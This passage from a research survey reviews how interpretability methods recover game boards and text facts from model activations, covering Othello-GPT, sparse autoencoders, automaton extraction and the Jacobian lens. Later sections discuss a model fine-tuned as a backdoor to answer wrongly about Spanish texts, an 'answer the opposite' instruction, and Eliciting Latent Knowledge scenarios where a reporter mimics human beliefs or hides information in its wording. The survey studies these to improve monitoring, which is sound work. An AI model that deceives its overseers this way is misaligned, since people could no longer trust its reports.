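A network can check every line from every empty square at once, so working out which moves are legal doesn't require such a chain of updates. There are 960 possible lines across all playable squares, directions and numbers of trapped discs, an average of 16 per square.

Lin and colleagues found neurons in the later layers that respond to particular lines of this kind. Singh and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could be about the label of any square, the latest move, or the discs it flipped. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row.

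Each path to a high prediction gives a list of conditions joined by AND, and the different paths are joined by OR. One path might be "C2 is empty AND D3 is yours AND E4 is mine", which describes the diagonal that makes C2 legal in the small position from the first section.

The trees worked best in the sixth and seventh layers. In the sixth (layer 5 in Singh and colleagues' numbering, which starts at zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity (R² above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Weighted sums of the same board features did worse, as did an older program for learning rules. The limit of four questions matters because a line that traps three or more discs involves at least five squares. Of the 960 lines, 428 are this long, although long lines are probably rarer in play than short ones.

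A good fit does not show that the network depends on these neurons. Singh and colleagues replaced the outputs of the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network's legal-move accuracy remained high. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the same neurons or set them to their averages, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute, but the modified network still contained all the neurons that the trees could not describe.

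A finer test targeted one line at a time. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one at random as the target and found the neurons whose trees respond to it. They then switched these neurons off in two sets of positions, one where only the target pattern was present and one where only the other was. The table gives the share of positions in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value:

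| Fall to below | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | Outer 48 squares, target | Outer 48 squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Because both sets of positions undergo the same ablation, general damage to the network cannot explain the difference. The effect is three to four times as large as in the control over all 60 squares, and four to ten times as large outside the middle sixteen. The abstract's "5-10 fold" therefore fits only the outer squares. Singh and colleagues suggest that the network uses more shared mechanisms for the 12 squares around the centre.

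The ablation also leaves much of the behaviour intact. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions where the target pattern was present. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also predicts these moves in ways that their trees miss.

A neuron's tree describes when the neuron is active but not what effect it has. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose trees best detected that G2 had just flipped. Two of them wrote the new label for G2 into the residual stream, while the other two had different functions. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves* describes a clearer case in a network for a 6×6 board. One component is active on boards where A1 is legal but makes the network less likely to predict A1 as the next move, so someone who inferred its effect from its activity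 alone would get it backwards.

Individual neurons may also be the wrong unit to analyze. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) rewrote each layer's computation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, again for a 6×6 board. Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each feature was active. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99, compared with only 1.8% in the sixth. Singh and colleagues found the opposite trend, with later layers easier to describe.

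The two studies differ in board size, what they count as a unit and how strictly they score the trees, so the trends may not conflict. Zhang attributes much of the remaining difficulty to the vocabulary, the board properties that Zhang had written down in advance. Those properties could not adequately describe between 13% and 20% of the features. An automated search for rules therefore still depends on someone guessing which properties the rules should be stated in.

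### When the moves come before the board

The modular design also predicts that the network computes the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found exceptions in the second half of games (see the section on decoding).

These exceptions could have come from the strict criterion, which required the probes to read all 64 squares correctly even though the legal moves may depend on only some of them. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the first layer at which the probes read 90% of the board correctly, and then for the first layer at which they correctly read a minimum set of squares that makes each legal move playable. Even with these looser criteria, the legal moves still appeared at an earlier layer than the board in positions late in the game.

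Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may either use a separate, simpler circuit for nearly full boards or make an initial prediction with simple rules and refine it in later layers using the board. Editing the board still changes late-game predictions, which fits either explanation. The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game, and Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network needs the full board less at that stage or has learned a shortcut because the full board is hard to compute.

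A second copy of the board, stored along other directions, could also explain why the moves sometimes come first. Singh and colleagues tested for one by removing the probes' directions from the activations after the sixth layer and training new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than random. This makes a second linear copy at that depth unlikely but does not exclude one that linear probes cannot detect.

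### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues study the rules by examining illegal moves, which they divide into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. Othello-GPT rarely makes illegal moves by itself. Of 1,000 games it generated, 885 were legal throughout, so they inserted illegal moves into recorded games and examined the activations after the sixth layer.

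A linear probe trained on labelled examples distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scores a random illegal move higher than a random legal one with probability 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5. A second probe, which also identified the kind of violation, classified 77.6% of moves correctly across four equally common classes. The activations therefore contain information about legality, but the probes' training labels come from the rules.

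Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. With hₜ for the activations after move t, it measures the length of each step:

dₜ = |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

It then compares this length with the average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same point in legal games:

gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

A positive g means the activations moved less than usual. The final score is √2 times the difference between the average g over the four moves starting at t and the average over the four moves before t.

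| Method | What it detects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | any illegal move | 0.94 |
| Step length | any illegal move | 0.68 |
| Step length | empty square, nothing trapped | 0.76 |
| Step length | occupied square | 0.60 |
| Step length, best sparse autoencoder | any illegal move | 0.75 |

The detector beats chance and does better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activations, but it is still unreliable. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, it catches 66% of violations and wrongly flags 32% of legal moves. It also cannot identify which rule a move broke. Cao and colleagues caution that the link between short steps and illegal moves is only a correlation, since they did not test whether altering the activations would cause violations.

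The detector may respond to missing flips rather than to illegality, which could explain the pattern of scores. A move that traps nothing flips no discs, so the network's representation of the board may change less than usual. A disc placed on an occupied square can still enclose a line of opposing discs, which may be why those violations are harder to detect. The detector would still give a clue to someone who did not know the rules, because it would single out moves that don't flip discs as moves normally do.

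### One network with two sets of rules

Researchers cannot tell from a network trained on a single game which of its parts are specific to that game's rules and which would serve any game on the same board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separate the two by training the Othello-GPT architecture on mixtures of games. They trained each mixed network on 20 million random games from each of two rule sets, without marking which rule set a game came from. One variant otherwise follows standard Othello, but when a move traps three or more discs in a line, only the two at the ends flip. In another, a player may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs disappear instead of flipping.

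The mixed networks represented the board in much the same way for both games, despite the different rules. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions. Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on standard Othello and a copy with the squares' names scrambled. The two sets of probe directions had an average similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The representation of the board therefore does not depend on what the squares are called.

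Sharing a board creates a problem when the games disagree. Suppose a move traps three discs in a line. Standard Othello flips all three while the variant flips two, so one list of moves leads to two boards, and both games may remain possible. The best prediction for a move m after a list s is then a mixture:

p(m) = P(standard | s) · [m legal in standard]/K₁ + P(variant | s) · [m legal in variant]/K₂

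Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of legal moves in the two games. If the games are equally likely and each allows five moves, a move legal in both should get a probability of 0.2, and a move legal in only one should get 0.1.

Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this to a small circuit. The part of the fourth layer that works on each position separately writes a signal that is large on squares where the two games imply different discs and near zero elsewhere, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on. Setting that head's output to zero reduced the network's internal preference for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer.

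Editing this circuit changed which rules the network followed. Chawla and colleagues gave the network move sequences that were still legal in both games and measured the probability it assigned to next moves that only one game allowed. Normally, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in standard Othello. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%. Steering the second-ranked head in the same way had no effect.

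Removing the circuit reduced the total probability of legal moves slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary legality score would therefore change little when the component that selects the rules is removed.

The network behaved differently with the variant that deletes discs. Of 20 million training games from this variant, only about 19 would still be possible under both rule sets at move 10. On move lists that fit both, a probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate, but one for the variant's board was only about 67% accurate. In effect, the network treated these games as standard Othello. Steering in the second layer raised the accuracy of the variant's probe to 77%, while steering in the fifth had almost no effect on the predicted moves.

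These experiments are good evidence that the choice of rules can be separate from the representation of the board. They show less about the rules themselves, because the circuit selects between two ways of updating the board, and Chawla and colleagues do not trace how either one computes the flips. The researchers also knew both rule sets and used them to find the circuit. Their results cover one architecture, pairs of games mixed in equal parts, and linear probes.

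### Extracting a finite automaton

An older approach is to describe the network as a finite automaton. The aim is to recover a complete set of rules without inspecting components one by one. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, some of them marked as legal, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol.

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, learns such a machine by asking questions. Take a cut-down version of the Connect-4 game from the previous section, with two columns that hold one disc each. The learner asks whether various lists of moves are legal by themselves, and whether they remain legal after one more move:

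| Moves so far | By themselves | Then column 1 | Then column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | legal | legal | legal |
| 1 | legal | illegal | legal |
| 2 | legal | legal | illegal |
| 1, 2 | legal | illegal | illegal |
| 2, 1 | legal | illegal | illegal |
| 1, 1 | illegal | illegal | illegal |

The lists "1, 2" and "2, 1" have identical rows, so the learner merges them into one state. The result has five states, one for each distinct row, as in the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the previous section.

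A trained network can answer these questions, because the experimenter only has to run it on the list. But L* also needs someone to confirm that the finished automaton is correct or to supply a list on which it fails, and nobody can check a network on every possible list. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a practical substitute. A recurrent network carries a single vector from one symbol to the next:

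hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The method divides the space of these vectors into a few regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, cruder automaton. When the two automata give different answers for a list, the method runs the network on it. If the automaton from L* was wrong, L* continues with the list as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one. The process ends when the automata give the same answers or time runs out.

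The method recovered small automata accurately. It also found short strings that some networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their test data. Weiss and colleagues extended the approach in 2019 to networks that predict probabilities. L* produces a series of growing automata as it runs. In 2021 Daniel Yellin and Gail Weiss looked for a repeated pattern in how each automaton grew out of the last, and turned that pattern into rules for nested structures such as brackets, which no finite automaton can fully capture.

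The method suits transformers less well because they have no single state vector. Each prediction draws on vectors from all previous moves, and the number of vectors grows as the game goes on. In 2024, Yihao Zhang, Zeming Wei and Meng Sun adapted extraction to transformers, for formal languages rather than board games.

The larger obstacle is the number of states, since L* needs at least one row for each. The simplified Connect-4 game has seven columns that each hold zero to six discs, so the smallest automaton has 7⁷, or 823,543, legal states. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, the number is about 10²¹. The rule in both cases is not to play in a full column, but an automaton cannot express it that briefly. It cannot treat the columns as separate counters, so it needs a state for every combination of column heights. Othello, with 60 squares that can each be empty, black or white, also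 has too many states for L*. A network's occasional errors increase the number further, because an exact copy needs extra states to reproduce them.

### When a list of local rules counts as the rule

An automaton for Connect-4 is correct and complete, but most people would not accept its table of 823,543 states as a statement of the rule. Lin and colleagues' finding raises the same issue for Othello-GPT. If the network contains hundreds of separate detectors for lines of discs, it is unclear whether it has learned the rule of Othello or only a substitute.

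A long list of detectors could still express the rule for legal moves. The rule fits in a sentence, but applying it to the whole board means checking up to 960 lines, and a list of detectors that matched those lines exactly would be the rule written out in full. An ordinary program can repeat the check with a loop. A transformer has no loop over the squares, and its weights do not force it to treat C4 and D4 alike, so it has to repeat the check in some form for each square. Othello-GPT has ample room for this, with 16,384 neurons in the parts of its layers that work on each position separately.

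Computer scientists face a similar question with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, each built for inputs of one fixed size. They count a family of circuits as a single algorithm only if a short program can generate the circuit for every size. It would help to apply the same standard to the network's local rules, once extracted, by asking whether a short description, such as "the same pattern, shifted to every square and turned in every direction", generates the list, and how many exceptions it leaves.

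By this standard, the evidence for legality is encouraging but incomplete. Many of the well-described neurons respond to lines that the true rule would generate. But the trees describe fewer than half the neurons in the sixth layer well, switching neurons off removes only part of the behaviour, and the squares around the centre do not fit the pattern of the rest. The evidence is weaker for updating the board. Neuron 421's rule ignores the colours that flipping depends on, so it is not a case of the flipping rule. A large collection of such rules can give the right board almost every time, but no short description of Othello would generate that collection.

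The two kinds of list should also fail differently. A full list missing a few lines would produce errors wherever those lines occurred. A collection of approximate rules would do well in typical games and fail where an unusual combination of discs makes several rules wrong at once. The chess networks in the previous section failed in the second way, with errors concentrated in positions that ordinary games rarely reach. Attacking the synthetic copy of Othello-GPT in a similar way, and recording which neurons were active when it erred, would show which description fits better.

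None of these methods has yet recovered a rule that the researchers did not already know. The decision trees take the squares' labels as input, and the experimenter supplies the pattern to look for. A person still has to recognise that hundreds of local conditions are all cases of "trap the opponent's discs between two of your own". The variants in *MetaOthello* could provide a fair test. One team could train a network on an undisclosed rule set, and another could try to work out a rule, such as "the middle disc of three stays as it was", from the network's components alone.

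## Domains whose state is only partly known

For Othello and chess, a rule engine can compute the full state from any list of moves, so there is a complete record to test a network's internals against. Readers of a novel or a medical report can agree on some of what the text implies, but nobody can write down the whole situation.

Knowing only part of the state weakens every test that depends on it. Probes can only cover facts that someone has thought of and can label. We also don't fully know what the correct result of an edit is. If we edit a language model's activations so that a character lives in Rome instead of Paris, the model should presumably name Italy as her country, but it is unclear whether her job or her friends should change too. And because no set of probes covers the whole situation, an edit may damage some other fact without anyone noticing.

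### Finding features without labels

One response is to let a second network propose the variables. The sparse autoencoders from the section on editing do this. They approximate an activation vector x by x̂:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which it is present. The vectors eᵢ, dᵢ and b and the numbers cᵢ are all learned. Training lowers

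|x − x̂| + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of x. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that the description of the activations with the lowest total penalty uses one feature for each fact that the network represents. Training needs no labels, but someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

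Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested this hope on Othello and chess, where the answer is known. They trained over 500 sparse autoencoders each on Othello-GPT and a chess network, using activations after the sixth layer. They kept only positions with White to move, so that "white" and "mine" meant the same thing. Some features detected a single fact, such as a knight on f3. Others detected a situation anywhere on the board, such as a rook attacking a queen.

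They scored the features in two ways. Coverage takes each property of the board, such as "D4 is white", finds the one feature that detects it best, and averages these best scores:

coverage = average over properties g of [ max over features i of F1(i, g) ]

Board reconstruction lets features work together. On one set of positions, Karvonen and colleagues listed the properties that each feature indicates with at least 95% precision, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On new positions, they predicted that a property holds if any of its features is on, then computed the F1 score of the whole predicted board. The best results were:

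| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random-weights network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The low scores on random weights show that the autoencoders found structure that came from training the network. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that their features divide up board positions differently than a person would. Suppose D4 is white in 400 of 1,000 positions. One feature is on in the 200 of these where D5 is also white, and another is on in the 200 where D5 is not white. Each feature is on only when D4 is white but misses half of those positions, so each has an F1 score of 0.67, and coverage counts only one of them. Together they identify every position where D4 is white,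 so they get a perfect reconstruction score.

The reconstruction score of 0.95 is less encouraging for unlabelled domains than it looks, because although the autoencoder learns without labels, the rule that turns its features back into a board uses labels to decide what each feature indicates. Someone who did not already know about squares and colours would have a list of several thousand features, many of which represent combinations of discs, and no score for checking which groupings were right.

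Looking for a single good detector for each state of each square is a harder test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search for such detectors in an Othello network. The first round found detectors for nine of the 192 combinations of square and state, compared with 180 for supervised probes, and all nine only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. Training the autoencoders on earlier layers and loosening a constraint on their weights raised the count to 33. The network still made illegal moves about 5% of the time, so it may account for part of the shortfall.

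*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) takes a more favourable view of sparse autoencoders. It compares them with linear probes on an Othello network and describes their features as more robust and better separated, whereas probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. The two views are compatible, because the board scores measure agreement with properties that researchers chose, and a feature for a property they left out does not raise the score. But the board also determines the legal moves, and edits along probe directions reliably change the moves the network predicts. By contrast, when Davis and colleagues edited a chess network through autoencoder features, the edits barely helped.

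The usual label-free measures of an autoencoder can also miss real differences. They measure how many features are on at once and how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces its activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features were equally good by these measures, but the larger ones had better board scores. Such scores can't be computed in a domain whose true state is unknown, so the difference would go undetected there.

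### Early evidence from language models

Before Othello-GPT, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of the situations described in a text in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They used short texts about beakers of coloured liquid and scenes from a text adventure game. To test whether a model represents the second beaker as holding a certain amount of red liquid, they wrote that claim as a sentence and encoded it with the same model. Their probe then compared the encoding with the average activations at the words that first introduced that beaker. For each beaker, the probe chose the contents that fitted best. The models, BART and T5, encode a whole text at once, so the activations at those early words can reflect what happens to the beaker later.

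Results of this kind drew the same objection as the Othello probes. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested state tracking through models' predictions instead of probes, got different results, and concluded that the models either do not capture the state or do not use it.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from a language model's activations at their names. The probes recovered a rough map and timeline, which is good evidence that the model organises such names by location and date. But a city's location doesn't change as a text goes on, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model tracks state that does.

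A probe that recovers the coordinates also does not show whether the model uses them, which is true of probes in general. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare such findings to reading a word from the ripples that block letters make in a pond, which does not show that the pond represents the word. The comparison fits especially well when the text states the facts outright, because the activations are then bound to carry traces of the words.

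### Decoding propositions from a text

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to decode whole propositions, such as "Alice lives in Laos", from a model's activations. Probes that only detect individual names and countries do not reveal who lives where. They used Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer language model, and short texts about two people. Each person has a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so every text contains six propositions.

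Linear probes detect the names and attributes. To connect them, Feng and colleagues build on an earlier finding that the activations at a word are roughly a sum of two parts. For the k-th person E and that person's attribute A,

Z_E = f(E) + b_E(k) and Z_A = f(A) + b_A(k)

Here f encodes the content of the word, and the two b vectors mark which name goes with which attribute. If we swap the b vectors of Alice and Bob and change nothing else, the model answers as though Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos.

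The remaining task is to find the directions in which these markers lie. Feng and colleagues first move both people's markers to their midpoint, which leaves the model guessing between the two countries. They then push a name's activations in direction x and an attribute's in direction y, with opposite pushes for the other person. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right answers, which starts at 0.5. F rises only if x and y match as markers, so the matrix of second derivatives

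H = ∇x ∇y F(x, y)

records which directions go together. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap the markers. They also worked on texts with three people, although H came from texts with two. Distributed alignment search, the trained method from the section on theory, found directions that could swap the first two people but not the second and third. When those directions replaced the ones from H in the decoder, it failed even on the simplest texts. This is a concrete case of a map that passes the test it was trained on and does not carry over.

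The finished decoder finds the names in a text and assigns each attribute to the name whose marker fits it best. Feng and colleagues built it using only template sentences, then tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared its output with the model's answers to direct questions about the text. In the table, "exact" is the share of texts for which a method got all six propositions and nothing else. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the decoded set and the true set, divided by the number in either.

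| Text | Questions, exact | Decoder, exact | Questions, overlap | Decoder, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, misleading instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
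| Spanish, backdoored model | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The misleading instruction, "Always answer the opposite", came before the text. It sharply reduced the accuracy of the model's answers but barely affected the decoder's. For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. After that, none of its answers were right. The decoder recovered fewer propositions than before, but still most of them.

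In another test, the texts gave the genders of two people in stereotyped jobs. The model and the decoder were both right more often when the text fitted the stereotype, but the decoder was much less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects the model both when it links people to attributes and when it answers from those links.

These results show that a model's activations can contain the facts of a text even when its answers contradict them, which matters for monitoring models. This is less surprising when the model is instructed to answer the opposite, because the instruction gives it no reason to misread the text, and it has to work out the right answer before it can reliably avoid it. The domain is also tiny, with three kinds of fact, fixed lists of possible values, and no facts that change during a text. With three people, the measure of fit did not clearly separate the second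 person from the third.

### When the situation changes

In Othello-GPT, the vector at the latest move holds the whole board. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in larger models trained on ordinary text and code. Each of their texts describes the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes. It ends with a sentence about one box for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

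They trained several sets of linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at that final word. One set predicted which of the 100 possible objects was where. For objects the text had mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3, against about 0.12 for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and accuracy came close to 0.9, against 0.5 for guessing. Probes for whether the text had mentioned an object also did well. So at that point the model seems to have information about all the objects, but to represent which objects are in a box only for the box it has to describe.

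A model could still work through the changes to that box in order, layer by layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order. They conclude that the model goes back to the relevant sentences in parallel once the question is clear, instead of keeping a running state. They suspect that it can do this because the texts name every object explicitly.

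Poor accuracy from a linear probe is weak evidence that a state is missing, as the black-and-white labels in Othello showed. Here, though, the same kind of probe succeeded on the queried box, and experiments on the model's components support the account. When an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name for every box, not only the one it left. The tag would therefore tend to hide an object later put into another box. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of error, found them in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

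If a model never assembles the full state in one place, no decoder can read that state from a single vector, and an experimenter has no assembled state to edit until a question arrives. The experimenter would have to edit the activations at each sentence that mentions the object. The updating condition for a correspondence then fails in its simple form, even when the model answers correctly.

### The vocabulary as a set of labels

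Feng's and Tang's teams could score their decoders because they had written the situations themselves. For ordinary text, an experimenter needs to get readable labels from somewhere else. Gurnee and colleagues take them from the model's own vocabulary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each word that tends to make the model produce that word, either immediately or later.

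Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. A small change to it affects the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. The lens averages these effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation vector by J(ℓ) carries it to the final layer, where the model's own output table W turns it into a score for every word:

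lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The function norm rescales the vector. Averaging across prompts matters because an effect in one prompt may reflect only how that prompt uses a concept, while the average keeps the general tendency to produce the word.

Gurnee and colleagues also use these directions to edit the activations. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how much of each word's direction the activations contain, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. They test this on a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is detectable with the lens in the middle layers. After the swap, the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6.

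Readers can check the answers against general knowledge, such as how many legs an ant has. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate concept, swapping that concept for another made the matching answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the swaps work because the "ant" direction already contains some "6".

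A harder test applies one edit to many questions. If "France" is swapped for "China", the model's answers about the capital, language and continent should all change to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the correct new answer first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the edit.

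Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of what an ordinary probe picked up had little influence of its own on the model's answer. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the unstated concept from averaged activations, then split its direction into two parts. The part that a few lens directions could express made up only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping along it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping along the rest redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers kept the lens part fixed.

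The most important result for state edits comes from an experiment in which researchers asked a model about Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the words of the question. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The lens detected the word "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages.

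The edit changes the model's answers to questions but not its continuations, so the model evidently has more than one representation of the language and uses them for different purposes. An experimenter who checked only answers or only continuations would wrongly conclude either that the edit had changed the represented language or that the model ignores the direction. In Othello, nearly every test of an edit measures the legality of the next move, so a split like this would be hard to see.

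A low reading from the lens does not prove that the model lacks the information. The model can break lines at a fixed width without any number appearing in the lens, and swapping numbers does not affect where it breaks them. When the prompt asks for the length of a line, the numbers do appear, and the same kind of swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of how the brain makes some information available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the work and an *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to which two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, contributed.

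The lens gives an incomplete description of a domain state because it lists words without the relations between them. A reading of "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" would not show who lives where, which the propositional decoder was built to determine. The lens may also miss concepts that have no one-word name, and some of its readings make no sense to people. The researchers consider the lens useful for monitoring models but do not claim that it would reveal every plan.

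### Decoders that learn what people believe

All these studies check their decoders on cases where people know the answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center consider cases where people do not. In their example, an AI system controls the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, using a network that predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and placed a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage would look normal, but the network's activations could still contain the fact that the diamond is gone.

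The owners want a decoder, which the report calls a reporter, that answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the activations. They train it on cases they are able to label. Two very different decoders would do equally well:

- A direct translator reads off whether the network represents the diamond as present.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and gives that answer.

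If the owners label only cases they judge correctly, the two give the same answer every time, so no amount of such data favours one over the other. They give different answers only when the footage is misleading, which is when the owners need the decoder.

The same problem is easy to reproduce in Othello. Suppose the only person available to label boards always overlooks diagonal flips, and we train the decoder on games in which none occur. A decoder that reads the true board fits the labels perfectly, and so does one that computes the board this person would imagine. With Othello-GPT and a linear probe, the second is unlikely, because computing the mistaken board would not help the network predict its training games. A language model, however, learns from text that people wrote, so representing what people believe helps it predict that text, and a probe may find those beliefs more easily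 than the facts.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider ways to make training prefer the direct translator. For each they look for a counterexample, a plausible story in which the method still produces a human simulator:

| Proposal | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Label harder cases with help from AI assistants | Fewer cases fool the labellers | The decoder simulates the better-informed labeller, and some cases still fool that person |
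| Penalise complex decoders | Reading off a fact should be simpler than modelling a person | The network describes the world in such unfamiliar terms that translating them is the more complex task |
| Penalise slow decoders | A human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning | The translation takes even longer, or the network has already done much of that reasoning |
| Require consistent answers to related questions | False answers should clash with one another | A person with a mistaken but coherent picture also gives consistent answers |
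| Reward answers that help another AI system make predictions | True answers carry more useful information | The decoder hides the useful information in its choice of words |

The standard is deliberately severe, because a counterexample only has to be coherent and need not be shown to be likely. The table therefore shows that none of these proposals comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that they fail in practice. The penalty on complexity is the proposal most similar to the small probes and linear maps in earlier sections. Its counterexample resembles the case of the black-and-white labels in Othello, where the better labels were easy to guess. Better labels may not be easy to guess when a network has learned things its users don't know.

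Experiments can address the weaker question of whether decoders trained on easy cases stay accurate on hard ones. Feng and colleagues tested this, and their decoder stayed closer to the text than the model's answers did. Their tests rule out a decoder that merely predicts the model's answers, but they cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Anyone who read the Spanish text would have correct beliefs about it, so both kinds of decoder would give the right propositions.

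An experiment can separate the two only if it includes the labeller's errors. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose came closer to this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, as if answering for a person with mistaken beliefs. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer. The result is encouraging, but the experimenters knew the correct answers and had installed the errors themselves. A model that had learned people's mistakes from ordinary text might represent them quite differently.

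### Checking new concepts by teaching them

When people cannot label a concept in advance, they may still be able to check whether learning it is useful. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), where they looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong chess players do not already have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. The board is fully known, but nobody knows which of its properties AlphaZero relies on.

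To find candidates without labels, they used the program's own search. In a given position, AlphaZero examines many lines of play and prefers one. Schut and colleagues looked for a sparse direction v, one with few non-zero entries, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ stands for activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for activations along a rejected one. Such a direction may represent something that AlphaZero is aiming for, but it may also be an accident of the positions chosen.

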